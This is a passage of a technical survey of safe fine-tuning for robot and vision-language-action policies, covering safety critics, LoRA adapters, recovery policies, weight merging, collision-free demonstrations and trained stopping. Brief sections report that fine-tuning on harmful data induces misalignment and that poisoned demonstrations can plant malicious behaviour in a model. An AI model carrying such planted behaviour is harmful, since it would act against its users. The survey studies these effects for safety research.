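| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 28.8% | 49.5% | 24.1% | 36% |
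| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.6% | 26.3% | 70% |

SafeDojo's lead in safe success on Level I comes mostly from completing more tasks. It collides almost as often as SafeVLA on Level I and slightly more often on Level II. AEGIS, which relies on barrier functions, has by far the fewest collisions but seldom finishes a task. SafeDojo has a clearer advantage over SafeVLA in the number of unsafe trajectories involved in training. Training one SafeVLA policy produced 4,282 of them in the simulator, while SafeDojo reuses 750 recorded ones for a whole suite.

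On one task, the trained policy touched the obstacle in 28% of its tests even though its predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the limit in imagination does not prove that the robot will meet it in deployment.

On real Franka arms, each method had ten attempts at each of five tasks. SafeDojo completed 38 of the 50 attempts, 35 of them without contact. WoVR, which also uses a world model but has no safety constraint, completed 33, but only 11 without contact. All the collision data came from simulation, and the real demonstrations contained no collisions, so some knowledge of what to avoid evidently carried over to the real arms. SafeVLA completed only 20 attempts, but 18 were without contact, a similar proportion to SafeDojo's. The comparison with WoVR may favour SafeDojo, which trains a separate policy for each task, whereas WoVR has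 one for each suite.

### Is danger independent of the task?

The term "task-agnostic", which Srinivasan and colleagues use for their critic, fits the indicator I(s) better. I(s) indicates whether the robot has fallen, which can be judged without knowing the task. The critic predicts whether a fall will follow, and that depends on the robot's body, the physics and what the policy does next.

A new gripper can change the robot's body without changing the safety critic's inputs. Suppose the critic takes the position of the arm's wrist as input, and the old gripper was 10 centimetres long. With the wrist 13 centimetres above the table, the fingertips had 3 centimetres of clearance. A 14-centimetre gripper would hit the table before the wrist got that low, but the critic would still rate the position as safe because its training data included many examples of that position with the old gripper.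 A critic that uses images might detect the longer fingers, but it would have no training data on their effects. If the new gripper has more motors, the critic can't evaluate its commands without a new input layer.

A heavier load can change the result of the same command. In the glass example, the slow reach had a 2% chance of a collision and a risk of 0.106. If a heavier load makes the arm overshoot and raises that chance to 25%, the true risk is 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.293, which is above the threshold of 0.2. A frozen critic that doesn't receive the load as an input still gives 0.106 and allows the action. Moderate changes may be harmless, and Srinivasan and colleagues' method still worked when they increased the friction under Minitaur's feet. But the SLowRL paper, which presents a method for fine-tuning walking robots, reports that safe regions learned in simulation can be misleading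 on hardware.

A task that requires contact can make the indicator wrong. If a critic has learned that touching the table is a failure, it will assign high risk to every action that wipes the table. The robot then discards all of these actions and falls back on the least risky one, which is to stay away. Raising the threshold enough to allow wiping would also allow harder blows, since a yes-or-no label counts them the same as light touches. SafeDojo has this limitation too, because it counts only contact with obstacles, and which objects are obstacles depends on the task. A milk carton may be the object to pick up in one task and an obstacle in the next.

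Defining failure by its outcome helps a safety critic carry over to new tasks. In their block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues penalised the arm for toppling a block but not for touching one, and it learned to nudge the red block clear of the others before lifting it. Unlike a critic that penalised every touch, one trained on that definition could carry over to other tasks that involve gentle contact.

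Developers will usually notice an overcautious critic, because the robot stops completing its task. An overconfident critic does not lower success rates, so they discover it only when the robot hits something. After a change of gripper or load, it may therefore be safer to record some deliberate, gentle collisions with the new hardware and retrain the critic than to keep using the old one. This probably does not need much data, since 1,000 steps were enough in Recovery RL, though that figure comes from a single simulated task.

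## SLowRL: low-rank fine-tuning of a walking robot with a recovery policy

In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) replace the learned safety critic with a hand-written rule for detecting when a walking robot is in danger. They also restrict what fine-tuning can change by freezing each weight matrix and training only a small correction to it. They argue that this restriction by itself makes the robot safer.

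### How low-rank adaptation works

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of W₀. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models, freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + (α/r) BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the correction. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the network at first behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

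A 512-by-256 layer has 131,072 weights. A rank-1 correction to it has 512 + 256 = 768 parameters, or 0.6% as many, and a rank-8 correction has 6,144. Over the whole network, Daneshmand and colleagues train about 99% fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

The robot runs on the sum of W₀ and the correction BA, so its behaviour can change even though W₀ is frozen. *Any2Any* (2026), which uses LoRA to move a humanoid controller to a different body, describes the method as keeping the source policy's "behavioral prior intact". The stored weights do stay intact, but the robot's movements may not. Because W₀ is frozen, a developer who finds that the adapted robot hits its joint limits can subtract BA and recover the old policy exactly, although the old policy may be no safer if the hardware has changed since.

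### The trigger and the recovery policy

*SLowRL* uses a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to trot and jump. Its policy learned both in simulation, with instructions on where and when each foot should touch the ground. Daneshmand and colleagues then put adapters in every layer of the policy network and its critic. Unlike a safety critic, this critic estimates future reward, which PPO uses to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected.

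At every step, a trigger checks the robot's state. If it predicts a violation, such as a pitch or roll angle beyond a safe limit, a recovery policy takes over and brings the robot back to standing upright at low speed. Daneshmand and colleagues don't give values for the limits or explain how the prediction works. They trained the recovery policy in simulation from a wide range of starting postures, with randomised mass, friction and pushes, and a large penalty for failing. The recovery policy doesn't depend on the task, so the same one works for both trotting and jumping.

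Unlike the learned critic in Recovery RL, a tilt limit needs no training data and doesn't go out of date when the policy changes. But it detects only tilt, so a robot whose body is level can still drive a knee into its mechanical stop or kick a wall. A recovery policy can also do little during a jump until the feet land, which may be one reason jumping remained the harder task.

It is also unclear what the policy learns from a rescue. PPO assumes that the policy in training chose the recorded actions, which is false for steps where the recovery policy is in control. Thananjeyan and colleagues relabelled such steps. Daneshmand and colleagues mention "safety-triggered resets", so perhaps a rescue ends the episode, but they don't describe how they treat these steps.

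### Failures during training

Daneshmand and colleagues counted mechanical failures, such as falls, collisions and joint-limit violations, during fine-tuning. The table gives the average number of failures per training run over four random seeds.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with trigger and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL (rank-1 adapters with trigger and recovery policy) | 0.0 | 2.0 |

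Adding the trigger and recovery policy to full fine-tuning cut failures by 47% on the trot and 75% on the jump. Switching to rank-1 adapters then eliminated the remaining failures on the trot and 89% of those on the jump. Daneshmand and colleagues didn't test the adapters without the trigger and recovery policy, so we don't know how often a policy with adapters would fall on its own. They also don't report how often the recovery policy took over, so a run with no failures could have included no dangerous moments or hundreds of successful rescues.

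The paper's text doesn't always match its table. For the jump, the text gives 27 failures for full fine-tuning with the safety mechanism, but the table gives 17.5. Without the mechanism, the text has the letter x in place of a number. It also claims a "zero-failure rate" for SLowRL across all seeds, although an average of 2.0 failures means eight failures in four runs. A later passage says full fine-tuning had fewer than 20 failures with or without the mechanism, which contradicts the figure of 69.0. These discrepancies don't change the ranking of the methods, and if 27 is correct, SLowRL's advantage is larger than the table suggests.

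The starting policy matters more. Daneshmand and colleagues deliberately used one that was highly sensitive to aggressive updates. This makes differences between the methods easy to see but probably also inflates them. A robot with a sturdier starting policy might rarely fall, whichever of the three methods was used.

The methods used different learning rates, 0.01 for the adapters and 0.001 for full fine-tuning, each tuned for the fastest convergence. A tenfold difference is normal. Daneshmand and colleagues cite Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which found that the best rate for LoRA on language models was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The higher rate doesn't necessarily change the weights more. With the Adam optimiser, a first step at a rate of 0.01 moves each entry of B by about 0.01. If the entries of A are around 0.1 and α/r is 1, each entry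 of the correction changes by about 0.001, the same as in full fine-tuning at a rate of 0.001. But a rate chosen for speed may be too high for a fragile policy, which makes the comparison less fair. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate would have been slower but might have caused far fewer falls.

SLowRL regained the performance of the original simulation 38% sooner than full fine-tuning on the trot and 55% sooner on the jump. If each run stopped at that point, SLowRL also had less time to fail. That can't explain the whole difference in failures, since 45% of full fine-tuning's 17.5 jump failures would still be about 8. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the faster learning to safety, because a robot that doesn't fall loses no time to restarts. The adapters and their learning rate are a likelier cause, since they also report that full fine-tuning learned at nearly the same pace with and without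 the safety mechanism.

### Smoother movement and exploration noise

Action rate is the size of the change from one command to the next, and a high value means jerky movement that wears out motors. From the start to the end of fine-tuning, it fell by 88.9% on the trot with SLowRL and by 38.9% with full fine-tuning. On the jump, it fell by 35.7% with SLowRL and by 5.7% with full fine-tuning. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the low-rank constraint suppresses unsafe, high-frequency commands.

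Exploration noise could produce the same pattern. PPO adds random variation to each action and learns how much to add during training. Suppose the network stores the logarithm of this amount, as is common, and trains it at the same learning rate as the other parameters. 100 downward Adam steps at a rate of 0.01 then reduce the logarithm by about 1 and the noise by about 63%. At a rate of 0.001, they reduce the noise by only about 10%. A robot with less noise moves more smoothly and probably falls less often, whatever the rank of its adapters. Measuring action rate with the noise switched off would distinguish the two explanations.

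### Which results come from a real robot

Daneshmand and colleagues used two kinds of test. They moved the policy from the simulator IsaacLab either to MuJoCo, a simulator that calculates contact forces differently and ran in real time, or to a physical Go2. They don't always state which kind of test a result comes from.

| Result | Setting |
|---|---|
| Time to regain the original performance, trot and jump | Simulation |
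| Failure counts | Not stated, almost certainly simulation |
| Action rate | Not stated, probably simulation |
| Comparison of ranks, frozen critic | Not stated, probably simulation |
| Jump reward over 60 minutes | Physical robot |

The failure counts almost certainly come from simulation. An average of 69.0 over four seeds means 276 failures on the jump alone, and few laboratories would put one robot through that many. The counts also cover trotting and unprotected full fine-tuning, whereas the hardware results cover only the jump and include no unprotected run.

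On the physical robot, 60 minutes of fine-tuning with SLowRL raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the same safety mechanism levelled off near −15. The match between the planned and actual foot contacts improved by 9%. This is good evidence that rank-1 adapters can learn quickly on hardware, but it isn't evidence about safety, because Daneshmand and colleagues don't report how many falls, joint-limit violations or rescues occurred on the physical robot. Their claim of "near-zero safety violations" therefore seems to rest on simulated falls.

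### A critic and a safe region that did not transfer

When Daneshmand and colleagues trained only the policy and left the critic frozen, the robot never settled into a good gait. The critic's final error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when it had its own adapters. A frozen critic still estimates the value of each state from the physics of the old simulator, so it reinforces the wrong changes to the policy. *TRACE* (2026), which adapts a humanoid controller to a new body, also gives the critic adapters in nearly every layer.

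Daneshmand and colleagues also report that learning the safe region purely in simulation was often ineffective because its boundaries did not match real-world contacts and dynamics, so a person had to define the region. They give no figures for this comparison. They list the reliance on a human-designed region as a significant limitation and want future robots to learn the region on hardware.

A person can choose a tilt limit for a standing robot fairly easily. It would be much harder to list every posture from which a Go2 can still recover when it lands a jump on a slippery floor. The limit also has to suit the recovery policy, which was trained in simulation and stays frozen. If the real floor is more slippery than any in that training, the robot may be unable to recover from a tilt that the person considered safe.

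### Does low rank limit the damage?

Daneshmand and colleagues call the low-rank structure "an intrinsic safety filter". In their view, fine-tuning with few degrees of freedom can't fit high-frequency noise or learn violent, back-and-forth commands. A small example shows what rank does and doesn't limit. Suppose a layer receives the robot's forward tilt and sideways tilt and returns a correction for each. With a semicolon between rows, its weights are

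W₀ = [1 0; 0 1]

One fine-tuning run weakens both corrections by 1%. The change is [−0.01 0; 0 −0.01], which has rank 2 and is harmless. Another run learns B = [−2; 0] and A = [1 0]. Their product is [−2 0; 0 0], which has rank 1, and the new weights are

W₀ + BA = [−1 0; 0 1]

The rank-1 change is 200 times as large as the rank-2 change. It reverses a correction that keeps the robot upright, so the robot now responds to a forward lean by pushing itself further forward.

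Rank does limit how many directions the change can affect. The response to sideways tilt is intact because A gives that input zero weight. In a layer with 256 inputs, a rank-1 correction leaves 255 of 256 independent input directions untouched, which should protect a policy from scattered damage by noisy gradients. But the remaining direction is trained to increase reward, and if moving dangerously fast brings more reward, one direction may be enough to make the robot unsafe. The effects of adapters in every layer also combine, so the change to the whole network is more complicated than the change to one matrix.

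The argument that rank 1 is enough for learning makes this worse, because an adapter with enough capacity to learn everything it can from the reward can also learn bad behaviour. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on language models, and attributed this to how little information a reward carries. If each attempt at a maths problem yields one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters.

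The best support for a protective effect comes from *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on maths problems and measured KL divergence, which is how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original ones. Divergence grew with rank, and at rank 16 it stayed at about a tenth of its level under full fine-tuning. Without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, full fine-tuning collapsed to a reward of zero, while fine-tuning at rank 16 lost almost no reward.

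They also derive an upper bound on the divergence for a simplified one-layer network. The bound increases with

C (2√r + √d + √k)², where C = η√k G t (1 + η√k G)ᵗ

Here η is the learning rate, t the number of training steps and G a limit on the size of the gradients. For the 512-by-256 layer, raising the rank from 1 to 8 increases the squared term by only 19%. Raising the learning rate tenfold, as Daneshmand and colleagues did for their adapters, increases C at least tenfold. The bound is too loose to predict actual divergence, and Rottman and colleagues present it as intuition. But both the bound and the matrix example indicate that the size of a change depends on much more than rank. Rottman and colleagues apparently used one learning rate in all their experiments, so the tenfold gap might shrink if LoRA had its usual higher rate.

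High rank can destabilise training. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a language model trained on hard maths problems scored between 73% and 79% with ranks from 1 to 64, then 4.7% with rank 128. A developer would notice that collapse immediately, but divergence and accuracy don't distinguish a small dangerous change from a small harmless one. Daneshmand and colleagues' comparison of ranks doesn't make that distinction either. They tested ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8 for 75 minutes each, and rank 1 earned the most reward, as it did when they extended the runs to 230 minutes. They don't report how often the robot failed at each rank, so the experiment doesn't show whether it fell more often at rank 8.

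### When the training data are harmful

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) measured harmful behaviour at different ranks, though in a model that answers questions about images rather than in a robot. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma3-4B on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about 250 unrelated images. Another model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question.

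The original model showed almost no misalignment, scoring 1.37. Fine-tuning raised the score to 39.12 at rank 8, 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. Gulati and Raval used the same learning rate throughout and kept the scaling constant by setting α equal to r. Lower rank evidently reduced the harm in this setting but did not prevent it, since the score rose sharply even at rank 8, the lowest they tried. They also found that about ten directions accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the model's internal activity during harmful answers, so the harmful behaviour should fit into a fairly small adapter.

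Gulati and Raval report the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a rank-128 model with 10% harmful data and a rank-8 model with 100% harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error. The rise between ranks 128 and 256 is too small to mean much.

The results depended heavily on the test. On text-only questions, the rank-8 model scored 1.19, no worse than the original, so a developer who used only that test would have concluded that low rank had kept the model safe. A robot developer who counts falls but not joint-limit violations could make the same mistake. A second round of fine-tuning, on harmless data, only partly repaired the rank-128 model, lowering its score from 70.71 to 40.79.

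Most robot developers don't train on deliberately harmful data, so fine-tuning on benign data is a closer comparison. *SPQR* (2025) examined this in image generators that had been trained to avoid unsafe content. LoRA often preserved the safety training at least as well as broader fine-tuning did, though among ranks 4, 8 and 16, higher ranks weakened it more. Its survival also depended on where in the network the safety training had made its changes, and narrow, localised changes were easier to undo.

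A large scaling factor can cancel the advantage of low rank. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an established recipe for producing broad misalignment in a language model with a single rank-1 adapter and α set to 256, which at r = 1 multiplies BA by 256. The paper also questions how robust the phenomenon is. For robots, Li and colleagues warn that someone who submits poisoned demonstrations to a LoRA fine-tuning service can plant malicious behaviour in a VLA without access to its full weights.

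### Other robots with small adapters

Fine-tuning a robot by training few parameters often gives lower performance than full fine-tuning. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a humanoid that had to walk to objects and handle them succeeded in 39.7% of tasks before fine-tuning and 90.7% after full fine-tuning, with LoRA in between. But both methods made the robot worse at keeping its base still while its arms worked. LoRA did less damage, increasing the base's position error to 2.6 times its original value, compared with 3.6 times for full fine-tuning. A drifting base could matter when a robot works beside a shelf or a person.

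Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *SHOES*, measured falls directly. They put shoes on a Go2, which changes the shape, weight and grip of its feet, and adapted a frozen policy of about 190,000 parameters by training 5,560 new ones. They used a small network, rather than LoRA, to rescale and shift the 128 values in the policy's last hidden layer, and then a linear layer to adjust the motor commands. The rescaling factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and the shift stays between -0.5 and 0.5. Unlike a limit on rank, these bounds restrict the size of the change in the hidden layer, but the final linear layer has no such bound.

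Tsuruhara and colleagues tested four unusual kinds of footwear in simulation, including skates and Japanese wooden sandals. The unadapted policy fell in 55.4% of tests and the adapted one in 6.3%, even though they had removed every safety-related term from the reward during adaptation. The original training had penalised falls, excessive joint angles and abrupt commands. During adaptation, the robot earned reward only for following the commanded speed and direction, because keeping the other terms made it stand still or walk timidly.

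A robot on the ground can't follow a speed command, so the task reward itself discouraged falling. It didn't similarly discourage approaching joint limits, and the published measures of stability and movement don't include them. Abrupt commands increased slightly, with the action-rate penalty rising from 0.725 to 0.790. Movement became a little rougher even though the adapter had less than 3% as many parameters as the policy, so training few parameters doesn't by itself produce the smoothness that Daneshmand and colleagues observed.

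Tsuruhara and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy on a physical Go2 in flat shoes for 30,000 steps, about ten minutes of walking. To keep the robot in a 3-by-2-metre area, they chose its speed commands so that it always headed for a point inside. It never left the area, suffered no damage and needed no emergency intervention. With shoes that make the robot fall often, an operator would have to stop training and set it upright each time, so the researchers suggest adding a learned self-righting policy.

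## Fine-tuning vision-language-action models on demonstrations from a new robot or task

*SLowRL* and *SHOES* adapted small walking policies by reinforcement learning. Developers more often adapt a VLA by imitation, using a few dozen to a hundred demonstrations of the new task. The training loss is then computed only on those demonstrations.

### How thirty demonstrations can erase a skill

This loss doesn't rise when an update to the shared weights ruins performance on an old task, so nothing in training reverses the damage. The network can also learn shortcuts from narrow data. If every demonstration shows the robot picking up a green cube, the instruction never varies, so a network that ignores it fits the data as well as one that uses it.

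*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in π0.5, a successor to π0. On ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, the unadapted policy reached for the right object in 70% of trials with new objects but never grasped one, probably because the grippers and camera position differed from those in its pretraining. After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations with a green cube, it reached for the right object in only 40%. This figure was 50% when the policy was instead fine-tuned on 15 demonstrations each for a red and a green cube. Both cubes were always in view in these demonstrations, so only the instruction indicated which one to pick up.

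The policy also stopped attempting to place objects. Before fine-tuning, it moved towards the container in 25% of pick-and-place trials, even though its grasp had failed. After it had learned to pick up cubes, it never did. Its success rate was zero both before and after fine-tuning, so on the real robot it lost a tendency to move towards the container, not a working pick-and-place skill.

The much larger loss, from 90.8% to 16.6%, was measured in a simulator called RoboTwin. Garg and colleagues first trained π0.5 on ten simulated tasks, then fine-tuned it on two block-stacking tasks. It learned to stack, but its success on six of the ten earlier tasks fell to zero. Fine-tuning with LoRA instead raised success on the earlier tasks only to 28.0% and lowered success on the new ones from 93% to 87%.

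They also separated the effect of forgetting from the effect of changing the robot. When they pointed the simulated head camera straight down, without changing the weights, success on the earlier tasks dropped 39 percentage points, from 90.8% to 51.6%. Fine-tuning then lowered it another 30 points, to 21.4%.

### Rehearsing the policy's own attempts

The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old training data with the new, but most developers who download a VLA don't have its training data. Garg and colleagues use the pretrained policy to generate a substitute. Before fine-tuning, they run the policy on the new robot with instructions like those in its pretraining, and record the camera images and the actions it outputs. They then fine-tune on an equal mix of these recordings and the human demonstrations.

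| Task | Setting | Before fine-tuning | Human demonstrations only | With the policy's own recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten earlier tasks | Simulation | 90.8% | 16.6% | 70.6% |
| Ten earlier tasks, camera moved | Simulation | 51.6% | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| Picking up a red or green cube | Real ALOHA | 0% | 65% | 90% |
| Picking up an object and placing it | Real ALOHA | 0% | 0% | 55% |

Every grasp in the real pick-and-place recordings failed, but the recordings still preserved the movement towards the container. The robot learned to grasp from the human demonstrations. In simulation, ten recordings per task gave 70.6%, compared with 85.6% for replaying the original training data.

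This method copies the old policy's behavior, including its faults. On the real robot, Garg and colleagues discarded recordings with unsafe contact, such as a gripper wedged against the rim of a basket, but they did not apply this filter in simulation. Recording also requires running an unadapted policy on unfamiliar hardware, which is how Josifovski and colleagues' KUKA arm reached its joint limits.

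Fine-tuning can change a robot's movements in ways that could affect safety, even when success improves. Garg and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned policy moved more smoothly than the unadapted one, which often raised both arms higher than the task required. Raised arms clear more of the objects on a table. The team did not count collisions before and after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the smoother movement left less clearance.

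Rehearsal had a more obvious benefit for skills that appeared in neither dataset. Garg and colleagues compared their policy with one trained only on human demonstrations of all the same tasks, and asked both to push a container. Picking it up instead could cause a spill if the container were open. Blind raters judged that the policy trained only on human demonstrations made this mistake in 43% of cases, compared with 16% for the policy that had rehearsed.

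### Averaging old and new weights

Another way to keep old skills is to fine-tune as usual and then go part of the way back. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, calculate each weight of the final policy as

θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose fine-tuning changes one weight from 0.8 to 0.4 and another from −0.2 to 1.0. With α = 0.25, the merged weights are 0.7 and 0.1. With α = 0.75, they are 0.5 and 0.7. The robot runs on a single network of the original size, so merging doesn't slow it down.

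On a real Franka arm, Yadav and colleagues used about 50 demonstrations to teach a version of π0 to wipe a whiteboard and about 100 to teach it to put plates in a rack. Policies trained with ordinary fine-tuning methods scored 70–80% in the setting where the demonstrations were recorded, but only 30–50% when the objects, background or camera position changed. The merged policies scored nearly 80% on the whiteboard and over 60% on the plates under such changes. They also did as well as the original policy in 44 trials of older tasks, covering 17 instructions.

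Merging worked better when the original policy was trained on more data. In simulation, merging only the language backbone was enough, and the vision encoder and action module could keep their fine-tuned values. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) applies parameter merging to a related problem, restoring the vision-language abilities that a VLA has lost.

Averaging two policies' weights does not necessarily average their behaviour, because a network multiplies its weights together from layer to layer. Suppose a policy's speed is 10 centimetres per second times the product of two weights. The old policy has weights 1 and 3, the fine-tuned one has 3 and 1, and both move at 30 centimetres per second. Merging them at α = 0.5 gives weights of 2 and 2 and a speed of 40, which breaks a limit of 35 that both policies obeyed before merging. Real networks often merge well when they share a starting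 point, but Yadav and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why. A merged policy therefore needs its own safety test, even if both policies used to make it have passed.

Merging also gives less protection when developers repeat it. Yadav and colleagues start each new round from the last merged policy, so each merge moves the weights back towards that policy, not the original. If every round of fine-tuning shifts a weight by 1 and α is 0.5, the weight has moved by 0.5 after one round and 2 after four. They tested two rounds on the real arm, and the merged policy kept the first task better than a policy fine-tuned on a mix of old and new data. A robot that receives a new skill every month would drift much further than in that two-round test.

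### Holding some layers closer than others

Unlike merging, which happens after training, *MAPS* limits changes to the network during training, with tighter limits on some parts than on others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first froze different parts of two VLAs to find out which needed to change. Freezing all the language layers made both VLAs far less successful, while freezing the vision encoders often helped. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning can destroy the depth information in a vision encoder. A robot that misjudges depth may also misjudge its distance from an obstacle, though they did not test this.

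Their method gives every layer a strength λ, highest in the first vision layers and falling in equal steps to zero at the last language layer. With five layers and a maximum of 0.5, the strengths are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. At each training step the algorithm does the following:

1. It makes an ordinary update.
2. It uses the gradient to check whether moving back towards the pretrained weights would lower the loss on the new task. If not, it leaves the update alone.
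3. If so, it calculates r, the increase in the layer's distance from its pretrained weights divided by the new distance.
4. It moves the layer back towards the pretrained weights by the fraction λr.

Suppose an update takes a layer from a distance of 1.00 to 1.25. Then r is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. At a strength of 0.5, the layer moves back by a tenth of that distance and ends at 1.125. At a strength of zero, it stays at 1.25. This slows drift but sets no fixed limit on it, so the layer can still move a long way over many steps.

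On a real Franka arm with 600 demonstrations of four tasks, *MAPS* raised average success from 40.0% to 72.5%. With changed objects, the paper reports a rise from 22.5% to 52.5%, but its four baseline rates average 25%, not 22.5%. In simulation, the gains ranged from large to negligible. On the LIBERO benchmark, success on unfamiliar tasks stayed at or below 7% for all four VLAs, with or without *MAPS*.

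The method has two gaps for physical safety. First, Huang and colleagues start from a vision-language model that has never controlled a robot, so the weights they protect contain no careful movements. Second, although developers could apply the method to a trained robot policy, the check in step 2 depends on the new task's loss. If an old detour around a glass makes the new demonstrations harder to imitate, nothing in the algorithm ensures that the detour is preserved.

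### Does a robot that keeps its skills also keep its limits?

Rehearsal, merging and *MAPS* don't target particular skills, so a method that keeps a robot able to place a cup might also keep it from swinging its elbow into the shelf. But success rates can't confirm this, and only the last two works in the table measured violations.

| Work | Physical robot? | Violations measured after fine-tuning |
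|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Yes, and simulation | None |
| Yadav and colleagues | Yes, and simulation | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, and simulation | None |
| *LIBERO-Safety* | Simulation for the benchmark | Collisions and excessive gripper force |
| *Teaching VLAs to Stop Safely* | Simulation | Dropped and fallen objects, commands at the controller's limits |

Yadav and colleagues' scoring sheet can easily miss collisions. They deduct a tenth of a point if the eraser flips over or the plate goes into the wrong kind of groove, but nothing if the arm hits the rack. They also chose α based on the merged policy's score in one changed scene, separate from the test scenes. A developer who also counted collisions might have chosen a different value.

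During these tests, the software also clipped the joint speeds that the policy commanded, so a fine-tuned policy could have output dangerously high speeds without any visible effect on the arm.

### LIBERO-Safety: learning from collision-free demonstrations

If ordinary demonstrations don't teach a robot to avoid collisions, developers can choose demonstrations that do. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERO-Safety*, a simulated benchmark, to provide them. A person marks a few key positions, such as where to grasp and release, and a motion planner computes a collision-free path between them. The researchers generated 500 paths for each of 40 tasks, kept 19,664 after human checks, and fine-tuned eight VLAs on these by imitation alone, whereas SafeVLA learned from its own violations.

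The tasks belong to four groups: grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a simulated person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding an object held in a human hand. Each group has three levels. Level 0 is the basic version, Level 1 adds shifted positions or moving obstacles, and Level 2 tests conditions missing from the demonstrations, such as new obstacles, new hand poses or reworded instructions. Any violation ends the episode as a failure, so the success rates below count only safe completions.

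| Task group | π0.5, levels 0 / 1 / 2 | OpenVLA-OFT, levels 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 78.7% / 59.3% / 35.3% | 50.0% / 79.3% / 1.3% |
| Working with a person | 84.7% / 88.7% / 83.3% | 68.0% / 80.0% / 68.7% |
| Obstacles on a table | 58.0% / 62.7% / 56.7% | 65.3% / 41.3% / 40.0% |
| Object held in a hand | 55.3% / 58.7% / 51.3% | 61.3% / 50.7% / 42.7% |

π0.5 had the best overall results. Its older relative π0, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, never reached 5% in the hand-held group, so safe data don't make up for a weaker model. Level 2 was hardest in grasping, where the objects lay at unfamiliar angles. For π0.5, unfamiliar obstacles made surprisingly little difference.

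Safe demonstrations seem to have greatly reduced collisions. π0.5 collided in 75.7% of trials without fine-tuning and in 60.3% after fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles. After fine-tuning on the safe demonstrations, it collided in 10.0% of level 2 trials with hand-held objects. Cui and colleagues don't say which tasks produced the first two figures, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The comparison also can't show whether fine-tuning erases careful behaviour, because π0.5 showed little careful behaviour before fine-tuning.

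More data of the same kind brought smaller gains. Increasing the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 lowered π0.5's collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0%. If each rate comes from 150 trials, as the test protocol implies, the difference is 19 collisions versus 15, which could easily be chance. OpenVLA-OFT's rate fell further, from 20.0% to 11.7%.

π0.5 did not simply memorise detours. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from a table, it went straight to its target, a movement that its demonstrations had not contained. But rearranging the objects on the table raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, while success barely moved, from 58.0% to 56.3%. Both collision rates rest on a small number of collisions.

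Most of the remaining failures did not involve collisions. In the level 2 trials with hand-held objects, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3%, collided in 10.0%, and failed in other ways in 38.7%. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped too cautiously, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. The tasks were feasible, since the motion planner, which had exact information about the scene, completed 87.0% of them without a collision.

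Collision-free data may also be part of the problem. Cui and colleagues list the lack of unsafe movements in the demonstrations as a limitation. A policy trained on them has no examples of what to do when the robot is already too close to a hand. Run-time filters, such as the one *VLSA* tests on SafeLIBERO, handle some of these situations.

### Stopping a task that has already begun

Sometimes the safe action is to abandon the task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested whether fine-tuning can teach a VLA to do this. They let an ordinary OpenVLA-OFT policy begin a task in simulation, then handed control to a policy trained not to perform it. They switched policies either just after the gripper first closed or about halfway between that point and the end of the task.

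Policies that never started a forbidden task often finished one already under way. One policy, trained to return the robot's arm to its home position, never turned on a stove when it controlled the robot from the start. It turned the stove on in 97.5% of trials when it took over early in the task, and in all trials when it took over midway. When it took over with a bottle already in the gripper, it didn't finish the task, but an object dropped or fell in 65% of the midway trials. A test that counted only completed tasks would have scored those trials as safe.

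Liu and colleagues' method, SAFI, trains the robot to hold still when given a forbidden task. They replace every action in demonstrations of the forbidden task with zero arm movement and an unchanged gripper command, then fine-tune on these and normal demonstrations of permitted tasks. Completion of forbidden tasks after a handover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls. Success on three groups of permitted tasks fell from 94.4%, 99.2% and 94.2% to 93.7%, 96.9% and 93.1%, respectively.

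Both parts of the data were necessary. Without the normal demonstrations, success on permitted tasks fell to zero. When the holding examples came only from the moments before the gripper closed, the policy completed nearly every forbidden task it took over, because it had learned not to start but had no examples of stopping with an object in its grip.

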